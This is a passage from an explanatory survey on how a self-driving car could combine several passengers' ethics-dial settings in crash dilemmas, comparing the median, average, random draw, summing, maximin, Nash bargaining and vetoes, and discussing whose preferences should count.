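The argument from the dial avoids this difficulty because it orders the passengers instead of the options. *Representative Voter Theorems* (Rothstein, 1991) calls a person in Ben's position the representative voter. Economists call the condition single-crossing, and *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* (Gans and Smart, 1996) shows that several other conditions in the literature on majority voting either imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it.

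### The average against the median

The car can combine its passengers' settings into one joint setting, which it uses for every decision. Two obvious choices are the median and the average. If the car can only swerve or stay in its lane, these give opposite results for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The median is 0.4, below the switching point of 0.45, so the car swerves. The average is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5, so the car stays in its lane, even though two of the three passengers want it to swerve.

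One can defend the average on the ground that Chloe has the strongest preference. Because the formula is linear, averaging the settings always gives the same decision as adding up the passengers' scores. But this defence assumes that the strength of different passengers' preferences can be compared, and their scores share a scale only by convention. A manufacturer could just as well mark the dial with the ratio between the two weights.

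| What the dial measures | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Same as *w* = | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on people inside (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Inside weight ÷ outside weight | 0.25 | 0.67 | 9 | 3.31 | 0.77 | Stay |
| Outside weight ÷ inside weight | 4 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 1.87 | 0.35 | Swerve |

The passengers' views are the same in all three rows, but the car's decision under the average changes between them. The median is always Ben's setting, because relabelling the dial leaves him in the middle. The average seems to have a serious weakness, since it makes a cyclist's safety depend on the units an interface designer chose.

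The disagreement between the two rules matters less when the car has a good compromise available. If it can also brake as described above, braking has the lowest score for any joint setting between about 0.38 and 0.57. The median and the average of *w* both fall in that range, so both lead to braking.

### Exaggerating under the average

The average also rewards passengers who misreport their settings. Suppose the car can only swerve or stay, and each passenger can see the others' reports and change their own.

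| Step | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Stay |
| Ana reports 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.43 | Swerve |
| Chloe answers with 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 | Stay |
| Ben answers with 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | Swerve |

Chloe cannot go above 1, so the exaggeration stops there. The majority gets the decision it wanted, but none of the three passengers is reporting honestly any more. If the car stores Chloe's setting and she later rides alone, it will put no weight on people outside.

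Passengers can't negotiate like this in the second before a crash, and they won't know in advance where the switching point will be. They can still exaggerate when they set up the car. Someone who expects the others to choose higher settings has a reason to turn the dial down, whatever the emergency. If all three care about the joint setting itself, and not just its effect in one emergency, Ana reports 0, Chloe reports 1 and Ben reports 0.2, which brings the average to 0.4, Ben's true setting. Ben can only do this if he knows the other two reports. Averaging therefore favours people who understand the rule and know their companions over those who simply report their true settings.

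### Why the median removes the incentive

Under the median, Ana gains nothing by reporting 0, because Ben's 0.4 is still in the middle. She can move the joint setting only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from the one she wants. Chloe can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which also moves it further from the one she wants, and Ben already has his preferred setting. Ana and Chloe can't both gain by coordinating their reports either, because any change that helps one of them hurts the other. A rule like this, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, is called strategy-proof.

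This argument assumes that passengers like a joint setting less the further it is from their own. The knob's formula guarantees that they never like it more as it moves further away. As the joint setting rises from Ana's 0.2, the car may switch manoeuvres at some point. Ana, like everyone whose own setting is below that point, prefers the first manoeuvre, so no such switch can benefit her. The same reasoning applies to the other passengers, and to a joint setting that falls instead of rising.

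The plain median is not the only strategy-proof rule. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered people who choose a point on a line and like other points less the further they are from their favourite. He proved that the rules that are strategy-proof, treat everyone alike and respect unanimous preferences all add some fixed ballots to the people's own, always fewer than the number of people, and take the median of the whole list. According to the survey, theorists often call these fixed ballots "phantom voters", and an equivalent form uses exactly one fewer of them than there are voters, so three passengers need two.

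| Fixed ballots | Joint setting | Action | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | Swerve | The plain median |
| 0 and 0 | 0.2 | Swerve | The lowest setting in the car |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | Stay | The highest setting in the car |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay | Impartial, unless all passengers are on the same side of 0.5 |
| ⅓ and ⅔ | 0.4 | Swerve | An approximation to the average |

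A regulator could set a default with the fixed ballots. If both are at 0.5, the car weighs all lives equally unless every passenger wants it to lean the same way, and then it leans only as far as the most moderate passenger wants. That is close to a mandatory ethics setting with an exception for unanimous passengers. Moulin concluded that where his assumptions hold, "it makes little sense to object" to the median or one of these variants. But his theorem doesn't determine which of them to use, and in the example that choice decides whether the car swerves.

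Passengers might also vote on manoeuvres instead of settings. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, proved that if the voters' preferences satisfy single-crossing, the median rule is still strategy-proof, and the strategy-proof alternatives are again medians with fixed ballots.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Without a shared dial or similar structure, strategy-proofness is almost impossible. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. As Saporiti states their theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. Unlike Arrow's theorem, which is about producing a joint ranking, this one applies even to a rule that only picks a winner, which is all the car needs.

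For example, X won under plurality rule in the seven-seat car, but the two passengers who favour Z can stop X, their last choice, from winning if they vote for Y instead. Other rules fail for other sets of preferences.

The theorem does not imply that passengers will often find a profitable lie or know enough about one another to use it. It also does not apply in every case. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. The single dial avoids the theorem by limiting the preferences that passengers can report. Choosing at random is another possibility, since *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covered only rules that do not use chance.

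### An even number of passengers

Suppose David joins the other three with a setting of 0.6. The two middle settings are now Ben's 0.4 and David's 0.6, and the vote on swerving or staying is tied two to two. Strict majority preferences still cannot form a cycle, but the survey gives an example in which two options both tie with a third, even though everyone prefers one of the two to the other.

With four passengers, taking the midpoint of the two middle settings brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The midpoint is 0.5, which keeps the car in its lane, but if Ben reports 0.2, the middle settings become 0.2 and 0.6, their midpoint is 0.4, and the car swerves as he wished. Always taking the lower middle setting, or always the higher, is strategy-proof but builds in a bias towards people outside the car or people in it, respectively. Adding a fixed ballot at 0.5 would be better. It makes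 the number of ballots odd, and it decides the result only when the passengers are evenly divided about which side of 0.5 to be on. The joint setting is again 0.5, but Ben cannot change it to his advantage.

### More than one dial

The cycle in the previous section arose because each passenger had three weights instead of a single setting, so no single order of the passengers fits every pair of manoeuvres. The survey confirms that natural extensions of Black's condition to several dimensions no longer rule out cycles. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) reports that the single-crossing argument still works for some structures with several parameters, such as voters arranged on a grid. On a grid, however, the choice between any two manoeuvres would have to depend on only one weight, and in a weighted sum it usually depends on all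 of them.

A designer could still take the median of each dial separately. Suppose the car has a fourth dial for delay, and the passengers choose the following weights.

| | Injuries inside | Injuries outside | Traffic rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The car would then choose manoeuvres to minimise delay alone. It would injure people inside and outside the car and break traffic rules rather than make the passengers late. All three passengers would prefer to be late, so the rule violates the Pareto condition.

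The average does better here. Its weights are about 0.27 on each of the first three concerns and 0.2 on delay, and a car that adds up harms using averaged weights never goes against a unanimous preference. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give another argument for the average when voters disagree in several dimensions. Under certain conditions on voters' preferences, no alternative can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favorite option. This result is more useful for setting a national default than for three people in a car, where two out of three is already 67%.

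### Two groups and an averaged car

Researchers also proposed averaging many weights at once to turn responses to the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged crash dilemmas, into a decision rule for self-driving cars. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how this treats minorities in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* In their model, the population consists of a majority and a minority, and the members of each group share one preference vector, a list of weights on the features of an outcome. The car averages everyone's vectors and picks the outcome with the best weighted total.

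Only a vector's direction affects the car's choices, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The angle between the two groups' vectors therefore measures how much they disagree. Feffer and colleagues assume that the outcomes the car must compare are spread evenly in all directions. The minority's share of the disputed decisions is then

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority's vector}}{\text{angle between the two groups' vectors}}$$

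Even if everyone is honest, this share is smaller than the minority's share of the population. By the formula, a minority of one third wins 32% of disputes when the two groups' vectors are 60° apart, 25% at 120° and 16% at 150°. The more the groups disagree, the more their vectors cancel out, and their average points mostly the majority's way.

This part of the result depends on how the switching points are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on a single dial, averaging honest reports settles exactly one third of disputes in favour of a minority of one third. Nobody knows how they are distributed in real emergencies, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

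Strategic reporting leaves the minority worse off. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its own true preference, whatever the minority reports. They then looked for an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group would want to change given the other's. With a minority of one third, an equilibrium exists if the two groups' true vectors are less than 150° apart. The minority reports a vector at 90° to the majority's true one, and the majority shifts its own report by 30° in the opposite direction. The two distortions cancel, so the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no equilibrium exists.

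Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate for this to happen, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. This is a lot to expect in a population of millions, where one person's report has almost no effect. It is more plausible in a car with three passengers, where a single report can change the decision.

They also consider other rules. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another kind of median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, is not strategy-proof in general. Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences, is both strategy-proof and proportional. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else,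 which may be unacceptable for major decisions. Feffer and colleagues don't think a better voting rule would be enough, and also recommend debate between the groups.

### A passenger who keeps losing

Under the plain median, Chloe's report has the same effect whether it is 0.41 or 1. This hardly matters on a single trip, but it matters if the same three people share a car every day. Suppose they are honest and the switching points of future emergencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At least two passengers disagree whenever the switching point is between 0.2 and 0.9. The table gives the share of these disputes in which the car does what each passenger wants.

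| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 71% | 100% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 86% | 43% |
| Random draw of one passenger | 57% | 67% | 43% |

A random draw gives Ana and Chloe the same shares as honest averaging, without rewarding exaggeration, but Ben loses the advantage of being in the middle. The car could make the draw at the start of each trip, so that everyone knows whose setting applies and can get out if they find it intolerable. Some of the objections to random dictatorship are weaker here than in a national vote, because the person drawn is in the car and shares its risks. But when the car has to choose between swerving and staying, a draw leaves a one-in-three chance that it will follow Chloe against the other two.

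## Theory: adding, equalising or bargaining over numerical preferences

The median and the random draw ignore how strongly the passengers feel. To account for this, a rule must use the scores themselves. The simplest such rule adds up the passengers' scores for each action and picks the action with the lowest total. Another, maximin, protects the most dissatisfied passenger. It finds the highest score that any passenger gives each action and picks the action for which that score is lowest.

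| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.495 | 0.825 | 0.495 (Chloe) |
| Stay | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.675 | 0.36 (Ana) |

Under both rules the car stays in its lane, although two of the three passengers want it to swerve. Under addition, the 0.45 that Chloe would lose from a swerve outweighs the 0.25 and 0.05 that Ana and Ben would gain. Under maximin, Ben has no influence, because the highest score for swerving always comes from the passenger with the highest setting and the highest score for staying from the passenger with the lowest. Those two passengers determine the decision, and adding three more who agreed with Ben would not change it.

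### Which comparisons each rule needs

Both results depend on the convention that puts the passengers' scores on one scale. If we halve Chloe's scores, the totals become 0.578 for swerving and 0.653 for staying, and the car swerves. It also swerves under maximin, because the highest score for swerving is now only 0.248.

Subtracting 0.2 from both of Chloe's scores lowers each total by 0.2, so under addition the car still stays. Under maximin it swerves, because Chloe's score for swerving drops to 0.295, below Ana's 0.36 for staying. Addition therefore requires a common unit but no common zero, since it offsets one person's loss against another's gain. Maximin requires only a ranking of which passenger is worse off, not the size of the difference.

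The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the possible rules depend on whether an observer can compare people's gains or their levels. They required a rule to satisfy independence and the Pareto condition and to treat people alike. If the observer can compare gains but not levels, addition is the only rule left. If the observer can compare levels but not gains, two further conditions leave only leximin, a version of maximin in which ties between the worst-off are broken by comparing the next-worst-off. The first condition is that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the result, and the second excludes the mirror-image rule, which always gives priority to the best-off.

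It is odd to base a moral choice between adding and equalising on what somebody can measure, and d'Aspremont and Gevers did not recommend doing so, since they thought that anyone able to make one kind of comparison could probably make the other. They also pointed out that adding takes no account of how dissatisfaction is spread, while leximin lets the worst-off person prevail against everyone else. In a seven-seat car, leximin would lower one passenger's dissatisfaction from 0.50 to 0.49 even if that raised the other six passengers' dissatisfaction from 0.10 to 0.48. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when both kinds of comparison are possible, the available rules must still be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

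### Scores without comparisons

Scores contain more information than rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that they do not avoid Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare Chloe's scores with Ben's and Arrow's other conditions stay in place. Under one of those conditions, independence, the rule can use only two numbers per passenger when it compares swerving with staying. If each passenger's unit and zero are arbitrary, Chloe's 0.495 and 0.045 mean no more than 1 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.1. The rule can therefore use only the order of her two scores, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

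For decades, many theorists concluded that a rule must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains why most of them now reject this. A rule can give up independence instead. For example, it can rescale each passenger's scores so that the best available option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, add them up, and choose the option with the lowest total. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, the totals are 1 for swerving and 2 for staying, so the car swerves. With two options, this method is the same as majority rule.

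Adding a third option shows the drawback of giving up independence. The car could also mount the pavement, which would certainly injure one pedestrian and put no occupant at risk. The original scores for this option are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so all three passengers would rather stay in lane. Rescaling now gives the following.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
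| Stay | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Mount the pavement | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.12 |

The car stays in its lane because the terrible third option widens the range of Ana's and Ben's scales, so their preference for swerving counts for less. As with the Borda count, adding an option that nobody wants has changed the decision.

A designer can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. The knob already does this because its two weights add up to 1, so an action sure to injure one person inside the car and one outside scores 1 for everybody, and an action with no risk scores 0. Adding the original scores is therefore also a form of rescaling, and it makes the car stay. If an action sure to injure just one occupant scored 1 for everybody instead, the totals would be 1.65 for swerving and 2.53 for staying, and the car would swerve.

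Baccelli argues that rescaling still compares people, because it assumes that the distance from best to worst is equally important for everyone. On this broader reading, the old claim still holds. The example supports it, because choosing any of the scales above means deciding how much Chloe counts relative to Ben.

Another escape keeps independence and uses the fact that a risk score has a true zero. Ana scores staying at 3.3 times swerving, Ben scores it at 1.2 times, and Chloe scores swerving at 11 times staying. These ratios stay the same if we multiply all of one person's scores by any positive number. Baccelli describes rules that use such ratios and satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions, provided that every number is positive. Such a rule could multiply the passengers' scores for each option and pick the option with the lower product. The products are 0.0120 for swerving and 0.0044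 for staying, so the car stays. But a passenger with a setting of 0 scores swerving at 0, which makes the product for swerving 0 whatever the others' scores are.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that adding up preferences follows from rational choice under risk. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with three premises, which apply to the car as follows.

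- Each passenger obeys expected utility theory. In effect, he or she gives every outcome a number and ranks risky options by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability.
- The joint ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
- If every passenger finds one option at least as good as another, so does the joint ranking, and if any of them also strictly prefers it, the joint ranking does as well.

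The knob's formula satisfies the first premise because it multiplies each harm by its probability. Harsanyi proved that the joint ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the passengers' scores, and the third premise makes all the weights positive.

When passengers share one dial, using a weighted sum of their scores is equivalent to setting the dial at the weighted average of their own settings. The theorem therefore permits any joint setting above 0.2 and below 0.9. Equal weights give the plain average, so the car stays, but weights of 5 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 2 for Chloe give 0.4, so it swerves. The theorem also covers only one group with fixed preferences, so the weights could change with every carload. Mongin (1994) proved an analogue for rules that must work for every set of utility functions, which is closer to a designer's task.

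Harsanyi's premises exclude maximin. Suppose the car chooses at random and swerves with probability 0.45. Each passenger's score then averages 0.2475. This makes the highest score lower than for a certain swerve (0.495) or for staying (0.36), so a maximin car would prefer the gamble to both of its possible results. This cannot happen under expected utility theory, because an average of two numbers is never better than the better one.

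Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the numbers in his theorem come from choices between gambles and do not measure well-being. Chloe's 0.9 shows that she would accept up to nine times as much risk to a cyclist as to an occupant, but it does not by itself show how much better or worse off any outcome makes her. Weymark (2005) argues in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that expected utility theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility.

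Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection. She argues that "well-being" had no single exact meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to define it precisely in his own way, and the dispute is mostly about words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also partly side with him, and add assumptions to the theorem to give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning. Greaves accepts a second objection, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum.

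The second objection is the serious one for the car. A designer can use scores that describe how people trade one risk against another without settling what well-being is. But the theorem does not supply the weights, which determine whether the car swerves. Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale of each passenger's scores.

### Bargaining and drawing lots

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for people who can agree on either a definite option or a lottery. Each person has a fallback, which is the result if they fail to agree. The rule picks the lottery that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks.

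Suppose each passenger's fallback is the option he or she likes least, and the car swerves with probability *q*. Ana then gains 0.25*q*, Ben gains 0.05*q* and Chloe gains 0.45(1 − *q*). The product is

$$0.25q \times 0.05q \times 0.45(1-q) = 0.005625\,q^2(1-q)$$

which is greatest at *q* = 2/3. Changing the unit of anyone's scores changes only the number in front, so Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit. Drawing one passenger at random also makes the car swerve with probability 2/3. With two options, the two methods always agree: if *k* of *n* passengers want to swerve, both give a probability of *k*/*n*.

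However, the fallback in this calculation is artificial. If the passengers failed to agree, they could not all get their worst result, because Ana's worst is staying in the lane and Chloe's is swerving. If the car would stay in its lane without an agreement, any chance of a swerve makes Chloe worse off, so she has no reason to agree to one. More generally, any passenger who likes the real fallback best can get it by refusing to agree to anything else.

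Adding the option of braking, with the same risks as in the previous section, separates bargaining from the random draw.

| Rule | Swerve or stay | With braking available |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the original scores | Stay | Brake |
| Maximin | Stay | Brake |
| Sum after rescaling from 0 to 1 | Swerve | Brake |
| Nash bargaining, worst option as fallback | Swerve with probability 2/3 | Brake |
| One passenger at random | Swerve with probability 2/3 | Swerve, brake or stay, 1/3 each |

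Before the draw, each passenger's expected score is 0.233. Braking scores 0.23 for Ana, 0.21 for Ben and 0.16 for Chloe, so all three would prefer braking to drawing lots. A random draw can therefore violate the Pareto condition when a good compromise exists, which seems a strong reason to look for a compromise first.

When no compromise is available, a car could decide by lot. Some writers, including Contissa and colleagues, accept this for ties, and *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) favours random options in moral algorithms. Giving Chloe one chance in three goes further than breaking ties, since it sometimes overrides a majority, but its appeal is that she does not lose every time.

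Under Harsanyi's premises, this attraction has no weight. The total for the two-thirds draw is 0.775, which is worse than 0.675 for staying. Greaves notes that critics such as Peter Diamond have questioned whether a joint ranking has to obey expected utility theory, and anyone who values a fair draw for its own sake has to agree with them. But the fairness lies only in the chances. If the draw selects swerving, Chloe's score is 0.495, the same as if the car had swerved without a draw. Relatives of an injured person may also find a random draw a poor explanation, although the manufacturer could record it so that investigators can check it.

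### Vetoes and deadlock

Giving each passenger a veto, to avoid imposing anything on anyone, fails when there are only two options and the passengers disagree. Ana and Ben veto staying in the lane and Chloe vetoes swerving, so no option is left. Without further instructions, the car will probably stay in its lane, as Chloe wanted. Requiring unanimous consent to leave a default therefore lets any passenger who prefers the default decide.

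Vetoes work better if passengers can veto only actions they find very bad. Suppose each passenger may veto any action they score above 0.3. Ana vetoes staying and Chloe vetoes swerving, but nobody can veto braking. The limit has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.2 Ana and Ben can veto braking as well and the deadlock returns, while at 0.5 nobody can veto anything.

Another rule gives each passenger one veto. If there is one more option than passengers, each passenger in turn can strike out one option, and the car takes the one that remains. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can choose between swerving, braking, staying and half a swerve, and each strikes out the remaining option they like least. Braking then survives in all six possible orders. But real emergencies rarely offer exactly one more option than there are passengers, and with only two options, the first passenger to strike one out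 decides the outcome.

### When passengers disagree about the risks

So far the passengers have all accepted the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Ana and Chloe are travelling in thick fog and the car must steer left or right. There is a cyclist on one side and a wall on the other, and hitting the wall would injure an occupant. Ana is 90% sure that the wall is on the left. Chloe is 80% sure that it is on the right. Ana would rather hit the wall and Chloe would rather hit the cyclist, so both want to go left.

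| | Setting | Probability that the wall is on the left | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Chloe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Average of both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

A car that averages the two passengers' settings and beliefs goes right, against the wishes of both, in what looks like a clear violation of the Pareto condition. But their agreement should carry very little weight, because one of them would change her mind if they learned where the wall was.

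Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term spurious unanimity for such cases, in which people agree on what to do but for contradictory reasons, so the reasons taken together don't support the shared conclusion. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting. Both therefore prefer to fight, but it would be strange to conclude that the duel is good for the pair.

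Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails in these cases. Suppose the joint rule, like each passenger, must combine one set of probabilities with one utility function. If the passengers differ in both, and some technical conditions hold, a rule that respects every unanimous strict preference must use one passenger's probabilities or one passenger's utilities. Under the same assumptions, no rule can satisfy the stronger Pareto condition that Harsanyi used.

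Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by respecting unanimity only where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They proved that the joint utilities must then be a weighted combination of the passengers' utilities, and the joint beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, counting unanimity only if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. In the fog no such belief exists, because Ana wants to go left only if the wall is more likely to be there, and Chloe only if it is less likely.

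Averaging beliefs has problems of its own. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, an observer should conclude that both drew white, and that the number is even. An average of their beliefs would still favour odd, because it leaves out what each of them saw.

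The knob avoids most of this because the passengers choose only the settings and the car estimates the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue generally for separating the two tasks, because deciding what to believe is an epistemic problem, deciding what to value is an ethical one, and there is no reason why one theorem should solve both. In the fog, a car whose radar locates the wall does not need Ana's or Chloe's guess. With one set of probabilities for everybody, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. In Mongin's terms, the car has become a dictator about beliefs, which seems acceptable as long as its estimates are better than the passengers'.

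They will not always be better. A passenger may know that children often run out of a particular gate. Beliefs can also affect how a passenger sets the dial. If Ben chose 0.4 because he trusts the airbags, and the car's estimate of the risk to occupants already includes the airbags, the car counts the airbags twice. Asking people to weigh injuries of equal severity, instead of crashes, would reduce this problem.

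The car's sensors may also support only a range of probabilities, such as a risk between 40% and 60%, rather than a single number. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto condition can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes even when they all share the same set of probabilities. Using one best estimate removes this conflict but hides the uncertainty.

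### Leben's algorithm: comparing harms instead of preferences

Maximin over the passengers' scores resembles the Rawlsian rule that Derek Leben proposed in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), but Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival, not their preferences. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, if the lowest chance is the same under two actions, the car compares the next lowest, and if the actions tie on every comparison, it chooses at random.

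In the blog's example, slowing down leaves each of four pedestrians a 5% chance of survival, and swerving into a wall leaves the passenger a 1% chance. Anyone not hit has a 99% chance. Leben's car slows down and hits the pedestrians, with about 3.8 expected deaths instead of 1.0. If the 5% and 1% were swapped, it would swerve. The rule also appears to reward fragility, since it protects the person with the worst chance of surviving, although such dilemmas are probably too rare to stop anyone from wearing a seat belt. Leben responds to the objection that the result is counterintuitive by arguing that every moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who did not know which of the five they would be might prefer his rule.

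Leben's car stays in its lane for Ana, Ben and Chloe, whatever their settings, because a 45% risk to the cyclist is lower than a 55% risk to an occupant. Under maximin over preferences the car also stays, but it would swerve if Chloe's setting were 0.6, because the highest score for swerving (0.33) would then be lower than the highest score for staying (0.36).

The two approaches lead to opposite choices in the earlier example, where one pedestrian faces a 0.9 risk if the car goes straight and three bystanders face a 0.6 risk each if it swerves. All four are outside the car, so every passenger who adds up harms multiplies 0.9 and 1.8 by the same weight. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all go straight, as would a car under any rule that respects their unanimity, but Leben's car would swerve. Contissa and colleagues object that someone who dies is no better off for having faced a risk of 0.6 instead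 of 0.9. They find the Rawlsian approach more plausible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity, as when the car must either leave one person paraplegic or cause three people to lose one leg each, though they call even that conclusion "very debatable".

Suppose Ana agrees with Leben and judges actions by the highest risk to any one person, while Ben and Chloe still add up the risks to everyone. With her weight of 0.8 on people outside, Ana scores swerving at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which reflects one person's risk. Ben scores it at 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, which reflects an expected number of deaths. Adding these scores makes little sense, even though both passengers used the same dial. A majority vote still works, and sends the car straight on by two to one. Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to this group, because Ana would rather toss a coin between killing one stranger and killing another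 than kill either for certain, and expected utility theory rules out that preference.

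## Whose preferences should count: passengers, owners and people outside the car

Somebody has to draw up the list of voters for a voting rule. Ana, Ben and Chloe are on it because they are in the car. The car's owner may be at home, and the cyclist is outside the car but could be injured by the result. Changing the list can change what the car does, even if the rule and everybody's settings stay the same.

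### Choosing the voters

Baum divides the design of any system that follows people's ethical views into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The designer has to make the first two decisions before applying a voting rule.

To see how much it matters whose preferences count, suppose Ben is ten years old, Chloe is his mother, and the car belongs to Eva, who is at home and has a setting of 0.7. Eva wants the car to stay in its lane, as does anyone with a setting above 0.45. The cyclist would want it to swerve.

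| Who votes | Swerve | Stay | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three passengers | 2 | 1 | Swerve |
| Ana and Chloe, because Ben is a child | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Ana and Chloe, with Chloe also voting for Ben | 1 | 2 | Stay |
| All three passengers and Eva | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| All three passengers and the cyclist | 3 | 1 | Swerve |
| All three passengers, Eva and the cyclist | 3 | 2 | Swerve |

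The way preferences are measured can also reverse the decision. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would go fast, while a car that followed her answers about how she should drive would save energy, and either method could be defended as capturing her true view. If Ben were an adult whose questionnaire gave a setting of 0.4 but whose driving implied 0.6, the median setting in the car would be 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the method, and the car would swerve or stay accordingly. Such gaps can be large. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity, and he attributes much of the variation to how researchers measured them.

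A manufacturer, an owner or a regulator has to decide whose preferences count before anyone gets in the car. The passengers cannot settle this by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote. As Baum points out, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### The case for the passengers

Early discussions of crashes were mostly about what the car should do, and the robotics website Robohub (2014) complained that hardly anyone was asking who should decide. The philosopher Jason Millar had invented the tunnel problem to raise that question. In it, a car must either kill a child in its path or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its driver. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Millar thinks the problem has no right answer and a fixed program would alienate users from their own moral convictions. He would let buyers choose an "ethics package",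 within limits.

Millar (2014), in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, compares choosing a car's ethical settings with choosing medical treatment. Physicians used to make important decisions for their patients, often deceiving them, but now need informed consent. Millar suggests that a manufacturer that fails to obtain a user's consent on a deep moral question has sold a defective product. Quartz makes the same comparison, using a cancer patient who decides whether to have chemotherapy, and calls it "paternalism by design" when designers decide the tunnel problem for the driver. Millar also describes the car as a moral proxy that acts on behalf of whoever chose its settings. If engineers chose them, the car acts on the engineers' behalf, even when a passenger dies.

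The medical comparison works best when one person is deciding about a risk to themselves. A patient who refuses chemotherapy does not endanger a stranger. Three patients can also have three different treatments, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe have to share one manoeuvre. If the car needed the consent of all three for each manoeuvre, each would have a veto, and with only two options they would reach a deadlock. Informed consent therefore makes more sense as a condition for getting into the car than as a rule for combining votes.

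Another argument for counting passengers' preferences concerns responsibility. Contissa and colleagues presented their knob as a way to give passengers both the task and the burden of the decision, leaving the manufacturer to ensure the car carries it out. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, considers that burden a reason against such a knob. The knob may free the manufacturer from blame only by making users solely responsible, and the injuries that follow from their setting might count as premeditated because users could foresee them.

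Voting makes the burden harder to assign. Under the median rule, the car follows Ben's 0.4 and swerves. If either Ana or Ben had reported 0.5, it would have stayed on course, so both contributed to an injury that neither could have caused alone. Chloe voted against swerving and may be the person injured.

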